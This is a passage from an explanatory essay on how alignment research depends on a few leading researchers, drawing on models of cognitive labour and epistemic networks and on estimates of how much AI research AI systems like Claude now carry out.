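The last row describes a field where people contribute a lot because of their position, which gives them a team, a reputation and access to the newest models. When the first researcher leaves, everyone else moves up and only the hundredth position is left empty. The first researcher's share in the unequal field is 8.7 percent whether their departure reduces the field's total contribution by 8.7 percent or 0.4 percent, so the share alone is weak evidence of how much the field depends on them.

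The row above it shows that if the second researcher gives up their own agenda to continue the first one's, the famous agenda continues but a less famous one ends. Most of the loss therefore remains, though it is easy to miss.

Adding people helps less in the unequal field. If another 100 researchers join and all rank below the first 100, total contributions rise by 31 percent in the unequal field and 60 percent in the more equal one. But these figures depend on the assumption that contributions add up, which Soares disputes. If the field needs one breakthrough that only the top-ranked researcher can make, losing that person would make the whole effort fail.

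*AI safety undervalues founders* makes the opposite case to Soares's, arguing that people who start organisations and training programmes multiply everyone else's work, and that several agendas, including AI control and interpretability, could absorb many more researchers. It adds that if the field lacks ideas, it should run "agenda incubators" to produce them. The writer, who runs an AI safety organisation and acknowledges the conflict of interest, reports that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers was growing only 1.25-fold.

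A critic replied that people without research judgement cannot steer such programmes well, and that the typical MATS fellow had become worse at thinking about AI risk. The writer answered that the programme's acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and that fellows' technical ability had risen. Both could be right, because mentors increasingly wanted people good at running experiments. A programme that selects for this skill will add many useful researchers, but it may produce few who could replace the first researchers.

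### Spreading people over approaches

Even when everyone agrees which approach is best, it can be a mistake for everyone to work on it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher showed this with a simple model in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and all of them agree that X-rays are more promising. If *n* of the *N* chemists use X-rays, the chance that someone finds the structure is

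p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that X-rays and guesswork would succeed with unlimited staff, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method can work. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, p₁ is 50 percent and p₂ is 30 percent.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists using guesswork | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
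| 20 | 0 | 49% |
| 14 | 6 | 68% |
| 11 | 9 | 69.5% |

The last row shows the best possible split. The twentieth chemist to use X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first to try guesswork adds more than five points.

Chemists who choose the more promising method will all use X-rays. If they instead want to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it, some will switch to the less crowded method. With these numbers, they stop switching when 14 use X-rays and 6 use the other method, which is nearly as good as the best split. Kitcher concludes that ambition can serve a field better than a pure desire for the truth.

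Competition for prizes may fail when a method needs a minimum number of people to be worth trying. A chemist who left the X-ray group would achieve almost nothing alone, so everyone stays. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once, and he concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a field more flexible. Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed its main goal together in this way. This is a good argument for having several leading researchers with sizeable teams, but not for having only one, since a single leader with that much influence could move the whole field onto the same method again.

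Kitcher's model assumes that chemists know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed, which he calls an idealisation. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions produces quite different behaviour, according to Weisberg's project summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that a good division of effort also depends on institutions inside and outside science. That objection matters a great deal for alignment research, where a few funders and companies decide which jobs exist. A researcher who notices a neglected approach and wants the credit for pursuing it may still find nobody willing to pay for the work.

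### When everyone sees the same results

A field can also lose a good approach because its members share results too quickly. Kevin Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Four medical researchers are choosing between an established treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, and each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which has a 16 percent chance of happening.

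A disappointing result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better, so each one a researcher learns about multiplies their odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. The most hopeful researcher starts at 66 percent. Their own result lowers this to about 56 percent, and they would keep testing. Hearing about their colleague's result lowers it to 46 percent, and they give up. The other three are less hopeful, so they give up too. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

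Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers. In some groups each person saw only two neighbours' results, and in others everyone saw all the results. The loosely connected groups took longer to agree but more often settled on the better treatment. Adding one central person linked to everyone made a loosely connected group faster but less reliable. However, when Zollman compared every possible network of six people, reliability depended mostly on the number of links, and not on how unequally they were distributed. In this model, then, a central researcher makes a group less reliable by spreading results widely, and adding links elsewhere would have the same effect.

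Loose connections make a group more accurate only under narrow conditions. In Zollman's model, the established treatment works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with other numbers. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of loose connections fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups were right 99.12 percent of the time and loosely connected groups 100 percent of the time. The fully connected groups took 20 rounds on average, and the loosely connected groups took 1,977.

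Loose connections between researchers therefore help only when a few people are comparing very similar options with little data. Research on aligning superintelligent AI may fit that description, because few people do it and they cannot yet test their methods on such a system. Much work on current models does not fit it, because experiments are easy to run and the differences between methods are often large, so withholding those results would mostly waste time.

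Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest better remedies than withholding results. A field can keep some stubborn researchers who keep testing an unpopular option, or its researchers can demand more evidence before abandoning one. In alignment research, the first remedy would mean funding a few dissenters to continue while everyone still publishes what they find.

Zollman's simulated researchers share data, but followers of a leading researcher may adopt that person's opinions, which is more dangerous. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a model in which people adjust what they say to match those around them. Their stated opinions carry particularly little information when everyone is linked to one central person. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman cites two experiments in which groups' estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected members.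 Unequal influence can still be useful. In models of how groups combine opinions, members with better judgement have more links in the most reliable groups. But in alignment research it may take years to learn whose judgement was better.

### The gains and costs of a close community

Alignment researchers save a lot of time by knowing each other. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer models are out. On the forum LessWrong, researchers can get detailed comments soon after posting. They also show unfinished ideas more readily to colleagues they know and trust, and shared methods help them build on each other's results.

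The same habits reduce outside criticism. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine learning conferences. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. Someone who thinks the community has the wrong priorities may struggle to earn that trust.

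Agreement within such a group can also be weaker evidence than it looks, even if everyone is reasoning well. Zollman describes a game in which people take turns guessing whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each privately draws three marbles and hears all the earlier guesses. Suppose the first person guesses red and you draw two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so their evidence for red is at least as strong as yours for blue. You guess red, and the people after you do the same. The tenth guess of red then adds almost nothing to the first. Likewise, if ten respected researchers join an agenda one after another, a newcomer or funder may be seeing little more than the first researcher's judgement.

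Biomedical research offers some evidence that this happens outside games and simulations. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) analyzes published claims about how drugs affect genes. For some claims, several of the supporting papers came from the same few collaborators, who tended to cite the same literature and use the same methods. These claims were much less likely to hold up when others tested them. This is only a correlation, and close groups may also choose harder questions. But it supports the worry that Summerfield and colleagues raised about overlapping authors in research on scheming.

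More academic peer review might not solve the problem. Transformer reports that overworked machine learning reviewers increasingly leave reviewing to ChatGPT, and that one major conference has condemned this. Some of the sharpest criticism of alignment research, including that from Summerfield's team, has also come from inside the field. A close community most needs people to judge work independently. For example, a funder could ask several reviewers to assess an agenda before any of them hears what the others think, and a team could ask outsiders to repeat an important experiment. Neither step would slow everyday work much.

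### What lets an agenda outlive its leader

An agenda is safer if its leader has written down more than the results. Collaborators of the life scientists who died seem to have lost mainly ideas. A successor will need to know which problems remain open, which attempts failed and why the leader thought the approach would work. OpenAI's Superalignment team published its first results within six months, so people at other organisations could build on them after the team closed. But a document can't pass on the skills that long-standing partners build by working together.

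Several people also need to be able to take over. If each potential successor has a 50 percent chance of being willing and able, an agenda with one successor has a 50 percent chance of continuing, and an agenda with three has an 87.5 percent chance. This assumes that the successors' chances are independent, which they may not be. When Amodei left OpenAI, several colleagues who might have continued the work went with him, and the company hired Leike from DeepMind. Three potential successors at different organisations therefore offer more protection than three on the leader's own team, who may follow the leader out or lose their jobs in the same reorganisation.

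Funding protects an agenda only if it continues after the leader leaves. OpenAI could close Superalignment because it employed the whole team, while the Alignment Research Center could continue after Christiano left. A second funder adds less protection than it appears to if both funders take advice from the same people or made their money from AI companies.

Finally, other people need access to the models, code and data. A student who has never met the leader can then repeat and extend the work. An agenda that depends on unreleased models can continue only where an AI company allows it, however well its founder has documented it. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't fully make up for missing another. The Alignment Research Center, for instance, has a written programme but few possible successors.

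All this is inferred from a few cases and from other sciences, because nobody seems to have tested which conditions matter most. An agenda can also be protected too well. In biomedicine, a star scientist's former collaborators may keep outsiders away after the scientist dies, if they still control the funding. A chosen successor and guaranteed money could likewise keep an alignment agenda going long after it has stopped being useful. Written methods and open tools carry less of this risk, because critics can use them too.

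### When AI systems do much of the research

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely alone. For the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models rated how much of each kind of work AI was doing.

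These figures cover all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so they do not show how much alignment research Claude leads. They also measure who carries out the work, not who chooses it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes deciding which problems are worth working on as the job of the company's most senior staff. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

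If people keep choosing the problems, a few of them could gain much more influence. At present, a leading researcher with a new idea has to persuade colleagues, students or a funder to work on it, and a bad idea may fail because nobody volunteers. Someone with enough AI agents could pursue an idea without persuading anyone. The coding study also found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, which would favour existing experts. In the invented unequal field, if AI made the first researcher ten times as productive and everyone else twice as productive, the first researcher's share would rise from 8.7 to about 32 percent.

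More people could also come to influence the direction of research. A newcomer with an unusual idea would no longer need to join an established team to get experiments done, and the shortage of supervisors might matter less. IT之家 reports Anthropic's view that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training the most advanced models, so small organisations might be able to afford it. If AI instead added the same amount to every researcher's contribution in the unequal field, and that amount equalled the first researcher's current contribution, the first researcher's share would fall to 1.8 percent.

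AI could weaken Soares's argument as well. He thought human assistants might double a leading researcher's speed. AI agents might do better, which would let the field pursue many separate approaches at once. But where each step depends on a new idea, agents would help much less unless they could supply some of the ideas.

AI models are getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude did so 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Picking the next step is still a smaller decision than choosing an agenda. But if many teams ask the same model what to try next, they may drift towards the same approaches without any person persuading them. The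 company that trains the model would then have some of the influence that a leading researcher has now.

In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI systems develop their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is least certain whether anyone could solve the alignment problem in this scenario. People might then have little say over the direction of research, even if many of them had previously shared in setting it.

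There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI is concentrating or spreading the choice of research questions. Anthropic's share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent within six months, too short a time for many new agendas to appear. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of alignment teams' topics before and after they began relying on AI agents. Such a comparison would need to record who proposed each project, because a field could study more topics while fewer people chose them.
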